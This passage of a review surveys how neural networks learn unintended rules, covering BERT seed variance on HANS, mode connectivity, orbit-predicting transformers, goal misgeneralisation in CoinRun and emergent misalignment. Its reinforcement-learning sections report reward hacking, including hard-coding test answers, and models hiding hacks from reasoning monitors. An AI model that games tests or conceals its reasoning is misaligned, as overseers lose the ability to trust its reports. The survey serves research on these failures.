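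Researchers have little theory for predicting when these methods will work. LaBonte and Muthukumar point out that Just Train Twice assumes networks learn the shortcut faster than the intended feature, and last-layer retraining assumes they learn both. Their theorem about XOR supports the first assumption for one small network.

### Blocking what a network has already learned

If a network has not learned the intended feature, changing the final-layer weights cannot supply it. Yunis tries to make networks learn the feature by training repeatedly on the same data and blocking whatever they relied on most in earlier rounds.

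The first round is ordinary training. For each weight matrix, the method then finds the three input directions that the matrix amplifies most and stores them as the columns of a matrix V. The next round starts again from fresh random weights, but every update to the weights goes through a projection:

new gradient = gradient × (I − VVᵀ)

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves the gradient unchanged, and subtracting VVᵀ removes the part of the gradient along the stored directions. The method also removes the part of the weights along those directions. Each round adds three directions to the list.

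The earlier regression example shows how this can work. The weights had to satisfy 2w₁ + w₂ = 5, and the intended solution was (0, 5). Suppose the first round ends at (2.5, 0), using only the large feature. Blocking that direction forces w₁ to be zero, leaving only the intended solution. But if the first round ends at (2, 1), as gradient descent from zero does, blocking that direction leaves only multiples of (1, −2). These give an output of zero on the training example, so the second round can't fit it. The method therefore depends on the first round keeping the features reasonably separate.

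Yunis tested the method on the stacked digits and vehicles, using a four-layer fully connected network. In the first round, swapping the digit for the other one made almost every answer wrong, while swapping the vehicle changed nothing. In later rounds, swapping the vehicle caused errors on more than 60% of the images. The network had started to use the vehicle, which ordinary training ignored, even though the data contained no group labels or exceptions.

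The new rule was less reliable than the old one. The later networks still fitted the training images but made more errors on new images of the same kind. A linear classifier trained on their middle layers distinguished cars from trucks with 69.3% accuracy, compared with 65.1% for networks from the early rounds, but this gap is only about as large as the variation in the later result.

Two simpler alternatives failed. Treating each weight matrix as a single vector and blocking that direction had little effect, probably because a network with so many parameters can easily satisfy the restriction without changing what it computes. Training with the Muon optimizer didn't lead the network to use the vehicles either.

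The method also stopped helping in larger networks. In the ImageNet experiment described above, features from ten networks trained with blocked directions reached 30.4% accuracy, compared with 29.8% for features from ten ordinary networks. Yunis suspects that the later networks learned the same features again in a different arrangement, for example with the units in another order. The projection blocks particular directions in the weights, but a network can compute the same feature using other directions.

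Yunis then penalised each new network for matching an earlier network in which images it treated as similar. A network can't avoid this penalty by reordering its units, and accuracy rose to 35.7%. Language models trained with this penalty, or with any of several related ones, did no better than a group of ordinary networks. The penalties reduced the measured similarity between the models' internal features, but the models' predictions stayed much the same.

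Even when blocking works, it produces a series of networks that rely on different features, and nothing in the training data indicates which network uses the intended one. Someone still has to choose one using a few labelled exceptions or other knowledge of the task. If the first round learns the intended rule, later rounds will move away from it.

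## Networks that score alike but work differently inside

In the previous section, BERT scored 0% on the HANS pairs that swap the subject and the object, which detect models that rely only on shared words. That score depended partly on chance. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT on MNLI 100 times, and its accuracy on such pairs ranged from 0% to 66%.

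All 100 runs used the same pretrained weights, training examples and settings. They differed only in the random starting weights of the final layer and in the order of the examples. The table shows that these differences had little effect on ordinary test pairs but a large effect on parts of HANS. The HANS rows cover only pairs on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer, and random guessing would get 50% of them right.

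| Test | Lowest run | Average | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MNLI pairs | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| HANS, shared words | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| Subject and object swapped (part of the row above) | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| HANS, unbroken sequence of words | 1% | 5% | 14% |
| HANS, complete grammatical unit | 3% | 13% | 24% |

On average, two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the ordinary pairs, so engineers had little reason to prefer one run to another based on that test. Even the best runs did only modestly better than guessing on HANS, so although they relied less on the shortcut than other runs did, they had not fully learned the intended rule.

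Some variation between runs comes from small test sets. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes 1,000 runs of BERT on another language task, whose error rates had a standard deviation of 0.80 points. With unlimited test examples, the estimated standard deviation was only 0.21 points. The HANS results vary too much to be explained by the size of the test set. With 1,000 swapped pairs and an average accuracy of 19%, random errors would give a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, but the actual standard deviation was 17 points.

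McCoy and colleagues suggested that the loss has many local minima and that training favors none of them over the others, so small random differences determine which one the network reaches. They did not test this idea, but other researchers later did, using the same 100 networks.

### When the usual test can't decide

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on new data from the same source. They distinguish this from cases where training favours the shortcut in every run because it improves the test score, as recognising the hospital did for the pneumonia classifier. In an underspecified problem, a better rule might score just as well, but nothing in the procedure favours it.

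To look for underspecification, researchers trained 50 image networks on ImageNet with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a run's random choices. Accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A run's accuracy on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on altered ones. The accuracy of a larger model, pretrained on far more images, varied less between runs on pixelated images but had a standard deviation of 1.9 points on low-contrast ones.

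They found the same problem in a medical system that detects eye disease from photographs of the retina. Ten networks, identical except for the random starting weights used in the last stage of training, performed similarly on ordinary test images. Their performance varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The smaller number of images from that camera probably doesn't explain the difference (p = 0.007). In a system for skin conditions, by contrast, much of the extra variation between skin types was consistent with chance.

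### The straight line between two networks

One way to test whether two networks have reached different minima is to measure the loss along the straight line between them. If their parameters are θ_A and θ_B, the points on the line are

θ(α) = (1 − α)·θ_A + α·θ_B, for α between 0 and 1

The barrier is the greatest amount by which the loss at any point on this line exceeds the average of the losses at the two ends, weighted by the point's position. If the barrier is close to zero, the two networks are linearly mode connected.

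The presence or absence of a barrier between two networks doesn't prove whether they compute the same function. In the examples from the first section, the loss (w₁w₂ − 1)² has a barrier between (1, 1) and (−1, −1), even though they compute the same function. The convex loss (w₁ + w₂ − 1)² has no barrier between (1, 0) and (0, 1), even though they use different inputs.

Independently trained networks usually have barriers between them, partly because their hidden units are in different orders. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) notes that the barriers often disappear once researchers account for such symmetries. Networks that share the beginning of their training often have no barrier even without this correction. In *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025), copies of a network saw the training data in the same order up to a chosen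 point and in different orders afterwards. The shared period did not have to be long for the finished networks to be linearly connected.

### Two clusters of BERT models

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found large loss barriers on the straight lines between some of the 100 BERT networks, even though all of them started from the same pretrained weights. They grouped the networks by the largest barrier on any section of the line between each pair. They measured the barriers using only the loss on ordinary MNLI examples, but the groups behaved differently on HANS.

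The 12 networks in the smaller group averaged 9.6% accuracy on HANS pairs where shared words suggest the wrong answer, compared with 30.1% for the larger group. On ordinary examples, the groups averaged 83.9% and 84.4%, respectively. The larger group still did worse than guessing on those HANS pairs, and it tended to do worse than the smaller group when the misleading clue was a complete grammatical unit. Juneja and colleagues infer that the smaller group ignored word order, while the larger group used grammar but relied on a different shortcut.

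They also looked at networks trained to recognise duplicate questions, which again formed two groups. Late in training, some networks near the edge of the worse group moved towards the better one, while those near the centre of the worse group moved further into it. So more training would not have moved most of the worse group into the better one. Group membership predicted performance on HANS much better than sharpness did.

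*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes sorting the networks by barriers as essentially equivalent to sorting them by HANS score. This slightly overstates the match. None of the 12 networks in the smaller group scored above about 16%, but scores in the larger group had a standard deviation of 11 points, so some of its members probably did no better. The groups also differed in ordinary accuracy, so part of the split may reflect how good the networks were overall. When Juneja and colleagues studied RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for longer, they found barriers of similar size but no clear groups.

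In one variation, Juneja and colleagues started the runs in nearly the same place by first training only the final layer, which is a convex problem, and then training the whole network. The strong grouping disappeared, but the scores on HANS shifted only slightly. Non-convexity can therefore help explain why the runs learned different rules, but reducing its effect did not make them learn the intended one.

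### Barriers around a known shortcut

In language tasks, researchers have to infer a network's strategy from its mistakes. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) controlled the strategy in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* by adding a shortcut to CIFAR-10 photographs, a small box whose position depended on the image's class. A network trained on these images relied on the box, while one trained on the original photographs ignored it.

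Both networks had a low loss on images with boxes, but the loss rose partway along the straight line between their weights, even after the researchers reordered the units to match. The loss stayed low along a simple curved path, so the two strategies were part of one connected region of low loss.

Lubana and colleagues call two networks mechanistically similar if their losses are unaffected by the same set of changes to the input, such as moving the box or replacing the background. They conjecture that two networks are mechanistically dissimilar if no symmetry can remove the barrier between them. They prove this only for a simplified task and a network with one hidden layer. They acknowledge that the converse is false, because networks with different strategies of similar complexity can be linearly connected.

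If the conjecture is right, further training with small steps may not change a network's strategy, because it usually leaves the network linearly connected to where it started. To test this, the researchers took networks trained on images of which 60% had a box and trained them further on 2,500 images without boxes. The last column of the table counts an answer as correct if it matches the box, so a network that ignores the box should score about 10%.

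| Method | No box | Box in the right place | Box in a random place | Box kept, photograph replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further training with small steps | 75.8% | 98.7% | 17.5% | 90.1% |
| Last-layer retraining | 71.6% | 95.1% | 36.3% | 57.1% |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 74.1% | 71.5% | 73.4% | 8.8% |

After ordinary further training, the network could classify photographs without a box, but it still classified by the box whenever there was one. This is probably because relying on the box doesn't raise the loss on images without one, so training on them doesn't reduce the weight on it. In the Waterbirds experiments, where last-layer retraining worked well, the new training set included birds on the wrong background, so relying on the background raised the loss.

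Lubana and colleagues' method, in the last row, adds two terms to the loss. One creates a barrier on the line back to the original network. The other makes the network's average features for each class similar with and without the box. The method worked less well with 100 classes, where accuracy was 42.7% without a box and 36.4% with a box in a random place. Like Group DRO, it requires someone to have already identified the shortcut.

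### Whether a basin holds one algorithm

The blog post *Visible loss landscape basins don’t correspond to distinct algorithms* argues against the idea that each basin contains one strategy. Its evidence comes from grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but does well on new data only much later. A common explanation is that the network first settles in a basin for memorisation and later moves to one for the general rule.

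Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed a network that learned modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. The parts of the network that would eventually carry out the general algorithm began forming near the start of training, while memorised answers still determined almost all the outputs. Memorisation and the general algorithm developed together, so the loss at any moment mainly reflected whichever was further along. Test accuracy improved only once the general algorithm was nearly complete.

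Commenters on the post disagreed about its implications. One argued that every change to the network's internal computation moves it into a different basin, so the network passed through many. This argument uses a much narrower definition of a basin, in which all points must share the same internal representations. Others cited the two studies of barriers. Another commenter replied that those studies link different strategies to barriers only along straight lines, and training doesn't move in straight lines.

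The disagreement depends largely on what counts as a basin. If a basin is any connected region of low loss, the curved path around the box shortcut shows that one basin can contain different strategies. Juneja and colleagues also found curved paths of nearly constant loss between their two groups of BERT models, though the loss on HANS peaked along these paths. If a basin must contain the straight line between any two of its points, different strategies more often have separate basins.

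Even networks that meet the stricter definition can behave differently. Yunis found regions in which every weighted average of several trained networks had a low loss. Each network was accurate, but few correct predictions were common to all of them. The absence of a barrier is therefore weak evidence that two networks work alike, though a barrier that remains after matching their units is some evidence that they work differently.

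### Equal errors from different forecasts

Two networks can have the same error and still give different answers. If the true value is 10, forecasts of 9 and 11 both have an error of 1, but they differ by 2. In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) measured both the error and the difference between forecasts for networks that predict how much the prices of large American stocks will fluctuate the next day. They combined four architectures with three optimisers (SGD, Adam and Muon), trained each combination 13 times and tested it on 564,795 observations.

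Of the 66 pairs of combinations, 59 showed no statistically significant difference in average error, but this doesn't prove that the errors were equal. Most errors were around 0.58. When Cortesi and colleagues tested for equality directly, 45 of the 66 pairs passed with a tolerance of 0.010, and only 10 passed with a tolerance of 0.003.

To separate the optimiser's effect from chance, the researchers trained networks from identical starting weights on identical batches and changed only the optimiser. In 11 of 12 comparisons, predictions differed 1.3 to 7.8 times as much between optimisers as between repeated runs with a single optimiser. The exception was the comparison of Adam with Muon on the transformer. Across the comparisons, the predictions differed by 5% to 17% of the typical forecast error, while the sizes of the errors differed by less than 0.7% of it.

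The networks also used their inputs differently. A recurrent network, which reads the past values one at a time, relied mostly on recent days when trained with Adam but gave more weight to a band of days further back when trained with Muon. When the researchers used the forecasts to build portfolios, the amount of trading varied by up to 58% between models with nearly the same test error and similar risk-adjusted returns before costs.

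A simple linear model designed by economists had a lower error than any of the neural networks did on average. But no one knows the right rule for predicting these fluctuations, so we can't tell from the study which networks learned something unintended.

### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, which is enough to predict where a planet will go. Isaac Newton later explained the orbits by a force that depends on the masses of the two bodies and falls with the square of the distance between them. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a transformer that predicts orbits also learns this force.

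Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences, each from a different solar system. On new systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. R² is the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for, so 1 would be perfect.

Vafa and colleagues then used a test they call an inductive bias probe. Under Newton's laws, a planet's future depends only on its current state (the masses, relative positions and relative velocities). They created 100 small data sets whose answers were simple functions of that state, and trained a separate copy of the transformer further on each. A network that had organised its knowledge around the state should give similar answers for similar states. This one often gave different answers for very similar states and similar answers for very different ones.

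They also trained the transformer to output the force on a planet, and its predictions were poor. To find the law these predictions implied, they used symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), where m₁ is one of the masses, so the force didn't depend on distance. When a comparison model received the true state as its input, the same search recovered Newton's law.

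Symbolic regression will return some formula even for predictions that follow no law, so the formulas are weak evidence on their own. The stronger evidence is that the transformer's predictions implied a different law for each sample, while the comparison model's implied the same correct one.

Vafa and colleagues found a related pattern in the board game Othello, where they trained models to predict the next move from the earlier ones. The models' top choices were legal at least about 90% of the time. When the researchers trained one of the models further to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong, but the wrong board allowed the same legal moves as the true one. In the probe, the models also tended to treat different boards as alike if they allowed the same moves. The original task didn't require the models to distinguish such boards, since the set of legal moves is enough to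 choose a legal one.

### Why the transformer fitted ellipses

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of the failure in how the transformer received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. The transformer represents each token by a list of 768 numbers, which start out random, so the lists for neighbouring bins are at first no more alike than those for distant bins. The network has to learn from the data which positions are close together.

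Liu and colleagues used a linear probe to check how well the network had learned where each bin was. The probe finds the weighted sum of the 768 numbers that best matches the bin's true position, and the match had an R² of about 0.86. The network had learned the rough layout of space but not its fine detail, and a circular orbit became four blurry clusters of points. The missing detail matters because the force depends on distance.

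In a simpler task with one coordinate, the quality of the learned map followed the approximate rule

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D is the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. However, the improvement slowed down with very large data sets.

Giving the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers avoids the problem, but small errors build up when the network predicts many steps ahead from its own outputs, and a simulated planet can fall into the sun. Liu and colleagues largely prevented this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to correct for errors. With the best settings for each method, ordinary numbers then gave better predictions than tokens.

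The network still didn't learn Newton's law, because of how many past positions it could see. For short time steps, Newton's law leads to the approximate rule

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

A network given only two positions has to compute the acceleration from the force, while one given a hundred can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve. Liu and colleagues tested both cases with linear probes on the networks' internal activity.

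| Positions the network can see | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The network with the longer context also made more accurate predictions, because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise. The loss therefore favoured Kepler's method over Newton's. To get a network that used Newton's method, the researchers had to withhold information that helped with the task, and they knew to do this only because they already knew Newton's law.

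A high R² shows that a simple formula can recover the force from the network's activity, but not that the network uses the force to make predictions. Linear probes also detect only the quantities researchers think to test for. The task was simpler than the one Vafa and colleagues used, because the sun's gravity was equally strong in every orbit and the network did not have to infer it. The result therefore suggests plausible reasons for the original failure, but doesn't establish that the same changes would fix the larger transformer.

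### Two networks that draw the same skull

In the orbit experiments, a network can still fail on new data. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that give effectively the same output for every possible input. Each network draws a single picture of a skull. It takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour.

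The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Users saw 15 images at a time and chose the ones they liked, and the software randomly changed the networks that generated them. The networks started small and could gain units and connections over the generations. Nobody set out to produce a skull. For the second network, Kumar and colleagues rearranged the evolved network into regular layers, replaced its weights with random ones, and used SGD to train it to reproduce the skull.

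The researchers could also draw each hidden unit's activity as a picture, because a pixel's position is the only input. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and separate units corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the network trained with SGD, the hidden units showed irregular patterns, and the two sides of the skull matched only in the final output.

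The researchers then changed one weight at a time. In the evolved network, changing some weights opened the mouth or closed one eye while leaving the rest of the skull intact. In the network trained with SGD, changing a weight usually distorted the picture and broke its symmetry.

Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network computes one idea, such as the shape of an eye socket, separately in different places, and entangled because changing one feature disturbs unrelated ones. They hypothesise that conventional training tends to produce such representations in large models too, and that this makes it harder for the models to generalise, create new things and keep learning.

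The pattern also appeared with two other Picbreeder images and with ReLU units. Examining units separately could have hidden order in the network, so the researchers also examined combinations of units, and still found disorder. They selected the weight changes shown in the paper to present both networks at their best, but published the full set.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of gradient descent. The evolved network grew gradually under human guidance and never had to match a target, whereas the SGD network had a fixed size and a fixed target. Kumar and colleagues say that evolution towards a single fixed goal would probably also produce fractured representations, and that other ways of using SGD might not. The choice of picture also favours the evolved network, because that network's own structure produced the skull, which people had selected for looking interesting.

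Learning a single picture is also very different from the tasks of most neural networks. The training data covered the whole image, so there were no new inputs on which the fractured network could fail. Changing its weights shows how easily someone could modify the network, but not whether it would do worse on a new task. Kumar and colleagues also cite evidence from a language model, GPT-3 (2020), which correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but got the same sum wrong with chickens, ducks and geese. This is consistent with separate mechanisms for counting different things, but Kumar and colleagues did not examine GPT-3's internal computation.

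*Are UFOs Real?* (2026) begins to test whether a network's internal organisation matters. It trains the main network alongside a second network that compresses the main network's internal activity, and adds a penalty when that activity is hard to compress. In the fastest version, grokking happened sooner than with weight decay alone. This suggests that encouraging regular representations can help a network find a general rule, but it does not suggest that fractured representations are what usually holds large models back.

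## Unintended behaviour learned in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Besides producing labels, forecasts or pictures, a network can learn behaviour, such as which move to make in a game or how to answer a question. In reinforcement learning, the network (called an agent) takes actions and receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts its parameters to make actions that led to a high reward more likely. In supervised fine-tuning, engineers train an existing language model further on example answers. Neither method specifies what the network should do in situations that training didn't include.

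### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward only for reaching a coin. The training levels varied widely, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent generally ignored it and went to the end of the level.

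The agent could still avoid obstacles. Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases like this, where an agent acts as competently in a new environment as before but as if it were pursuing a different reward, and so scores poorly on the real one. Going to the coin and going right had earned the same reward on every training level, just as shape and location had both separated the stars from the moons.

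They found similar behaviour in three other tasks:

| Training levels | Test levels | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Maze with cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the top right corner |
| Maze with a yellow line as the target | A yellow gem and a red line | Went to the gem 89% of the time |
| Twice as many chests as keys, with a reward for each chest opened | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

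The results were consistent across random seeds, whereas the 100 BERT runs varied widely in their HANS scores. This consistency suggests that training favoured these rules over the intended ones. The yellow gem is a less clear case, because choosing it is a mistake only if the designers cared about the target's shape and not its colour.

In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in only 2% of the training levels made the agent go for the coin far more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. In the maze, however, the agent kept using location until the cheese could appear in quite a large region.

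One agent can learn two different substitutes for the intended goal. The CoinRun agent had an actor, which chose the actions, and a critic, which predicted future reward and guided the actor's training. The critic's predictions were highest near the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the actor went through it and kept moving right in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall, although the critic's prediction peaked just before the wall.

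### When the reward pays for the wrong thing

In CoinRun the reward was correct, and the agent got less of it by ignoring the coin. In reward hacking, the agent gets a high reward for doing something the designers didn't want. For example, if engineers reward a coding model whenever its program passes a fixed set of tests, the model can earn the full reward with a program that recognises the test inputs and returns stored answers.

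The two problems call for different remedies. Going right and going to the coin earn the same reward during training, so the outcome depends on which one training favours. Adding levels where their rewards differ can break the tie. A hack, however, may score higher than an honest solution, for instance when the honest program fails a difficult test. Even an optimiser that always found the global minimum would then produce the hack, so engineers have to change the reward or prevent the hack.

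The problem may be getting smaller in the newest systems. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

Penalising hacks can create a new ambiguity, because a model may be able to avoid the penalty either by not hacking or by not mentioning the hack. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives evidence of this from a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results. Language about hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26% and the share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, the frequency of such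 language stayed roughly constant, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the drop.

### From insecure code to harmful advice

In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning can teach a language model behaviour that its training examples do not contain. They fine-tuned safety-trained models on answers containing code with security flaws that users had not asked for. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the models began to give toxic and harmful answers to general questions as well. This effect, called emergent misalignment, was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

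Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect. The effect also largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same insecure code as material for a security course. The result therefore depended on both the insecure code and the context in which the model gave it.

At least two rules fit the insecure examples: insert flaws when a user asks for code, or be harmful in general. The examples contain only coding requests, so they don't show which rule should apply to a question about health or money. Many people would have guessed the narrower rule. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that experts surveyed before publication found the result highly unexpected.

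The effect can occur in small models and can result from a small change to the weights. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reproduced it in three families of models, some with only 0.5 billion parameters. A single rank-1 adapter was enough to produce it. Such an adapter keeps the original weights fixed and adds to one weight matrix the product of one column of numbers and one row.

Emergent misalignment also occurs outside supervised fine-tuning. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) reports it after reinforcement learning on reasoning models, and *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which it resulted from reward hacking. The behaviour varies with the training data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that training on insecure code tends to make models seek control and violate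 privacy, while training on bad advice leads them to recommend harmful things directly.

### Searching for a narrower solution

If fine-tuning can end at many different minima, perhaps some of them fit the training examples without the broad effect. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for such minima by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules, which control how the step size changes during training. Some schedules repeatedly raised the step size, which might move training from one basin to another.

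They then compared pairs of runs in which the one with the lower training loss also gave better-aligned answers, and recorded the largest difference in alignment. This difference shrank steadily as they evaluated more answers, as it would if it were mostly noise. They found no strong run that was better aligned at a similar or lower loss. Across models and data sets, misalignment usually increased as the training loss fell.

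Zhang and colleagues conclude that the runs may have reached the same minimum, or different minima that all produce the effect. The search covered only one model and one data set, and used adapters instead of adjusting all the weights. The search makes it less likely that the effect comes from landing in an unlucky basin, but doesn't rule it out.

*Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises an argument by Soligo and colleagues that the broad solution is more stable and has a lower loss than one specific to the task. If this is right, the narrow solution would be hard to find, even though it could also fit the examples.

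Some of the misalignment may come from losing earlier safety training rather than from learning harmful behaviour. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on human-written chemistry answers from an online forum. One data set contained the most upvoted answer to each question, and the other contained the most downvoted. Both produced broad misalignment, though the downvoted answers produced more. The most upvoted answers seem unlikely to have taught the models a harmful rule.

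The harmlessness scores of the fine-tuned models were also weakly correlated with those of the original pretrained model, at about 0.3 on average across two large sets of questions. This would make sense if fine-tuning partly restored the behaviour from before any safety training, but a correlation this low leaves most of the variation unexplained.

### Distance, format and length

Li and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation. They measured how far 822 prompts from real chatbot conversations were from the fine-tuning data, using the model's internal activity before fine-tuning. The closer a prompt was to the data, the more harmful the model's answer tended to be after fine-tuning. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data set, compared with −0.07 for the models before fine-tuning.

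These correlations use averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, at the layer where the relationship was strongest, so they overstate how well distance predicts a single answer. They predict where the harmful behaviour will spread but do not fully explain why it spreads.

The format of the training data also affected misalignment. Li and colleagues rewrote bad advice as programming tasks with the same wrong content, and rewrote the insecure code as advice. In one of the original advice examples, a user asks whether a new exercise routine affects blood donation, and the assistant wrongly answers that it rules out donating for at least six months. Changing the format reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. Most test questions resemble requests for advice more than requests for code, so training on advice may generalise to them more easily.

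They also dispute the popular explanation that the model takes on an evil persona. They compared fine-tuned models with models that had only been instructed to be evil. Across four models, the average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.75 after fine-tuning but only −0.08 with the instruction. However, the difference did not hold for Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, where the correlations were almost the same, at −0.65 and −0.66.

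*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports the persona explanation with an intervention. It identifies a small set of directions in a model's internal activity that four unrelated domains share before fine-tuning. Removing activity along these directions throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%. Adding activity along them to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

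Li and colleagues found much less overlap between some data sets. In Olmo, the misalignment directions they extracted after fine-tuning on medical and financial advice were similar (a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical), but the directions for medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice raised its misalignment rate from 4.48% to 15.28%. The two studies may disagree partly because the other one looked for shared directions before fine-tuning, while Li and colleagues extracted them afterwards. Still, intervening on a direction found with one data set isn't necessarily safe in a model trained on another.

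Another challenge concerns how easily the effect can be reversed. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Misalignment rose sharply in the first phase, fell within about 40 examples of safe advice, and didn't return in the third phase. A small amount of safe advice seemed to have made the model resistant to becoming misaligned again.

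But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues gave the two sets similar lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and risky advice could make the model misaligned again. Length had been a spurious feature that distinguished safe answers from risky ones in the training data. The researchers reproduced the original effect, so their results mainly cast doubt on claims about its reversal.

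### How much carries over from small networks

The clearest parallel is in CoinRun, where a few exceptions were enough to change which rule the agent learned. It is less certain why the agent learns to "go right" without them. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitutes that are simpler than the intended goal or that provide more frequent feedback. This resembles the earlier finding that networks tend to rely on more available features, but the researchers didn't measure availability or track the order of learning.

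Reinforcement learning is also more complicated than the small supervised models because an agent's actions affect what it sees next. Once an agent has learned to run right, it may rarely experience what happens when it turns back for a coin. The formulas for gradient starvation assume that the training examples don't depend on the network, so they don't apply directly to reinforcement learning.

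The success of rank-1 adapters shows that a low-rank change is enough to produce emergent misalignment. The researchers imposed the rank limit themselves, so the result does not establish whether gradient descent would find a low-rank solution without it.

The earlier regression example may explain the broad effect. The model was trained on one input, with a large feature of 2 and a small feature of 1, and gradient descent from zero ended at the weights (2, 1), with an output of 5. Suppose the output measures harmfulness, the large feature is active on every kind of prompt, and the small one is active only on requests for code. A prompt that isn't about code, which training never included, then has the features (2, 0) and gets an output of 4. The narrow solution, (0, 5), would give it an output of 0 but needs much larger weights.

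This toy model also reproduces the weaker effect on less similar prompts. A prompt with the features (1, 0), which shares less of the large feature, gets an output of only 2. In a real network, the neural tangent kernel would measure how much training on one prompt changes the output on another. Li and colleagues measured the similarity of internal activity instead, so their results are consistent with this explanation but don't test it.

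One experiment counts against a simple version of this explanation. In the regression example, blocking updates to the large feature's weight would force training to find the narrow solution. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tried something similar by removing the shared directions from the gradient instead of from the model's activity, but the misalignment rate barely changed. A deep network may be able to produce the same internal activity by changing other weights, as Yunis's larger networks may have done.

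## How human learning compares

Animals take shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by small differences in the colour of its walls, which was surprising because rats see colour poorly. The rats were smelling the paint, and the ability disappeared when the researchers controlled for smell. The story is a personal account from the researcher Nicholas Rawlins, but the problem is familiar enough in animal research to have a name, unintended cue learning.

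Learning that one cue, such as a flash of light, predicts food can keep an animal from learning that a second cue predicts it equally well. Psychologists call this blocking, and it resembles gradient starvation in neural networks.

Students who memorise a textbook can do well on a multiple-choice exam without understanding the subject. Geirhos and colleagues cite research showing that this approach, known as surface learning, helps on such exams but tends to fail on essay questions. A multiple-choice exam has the same weakness as testing a neural network on data similar to its training data. A student who keeps getting good grades also has little reason to study differently.

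### A rule with two exceptions

*Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared people and networks on the same task. The 207 participants learned to sort pictures of bugs into good and bad. The bugs differed in wing shape, body pattern and antennae, with two versions of each, which made eight bugs in all. A single feature, such as the wings, gave the right answer for six of them, and the other two were exceptions.

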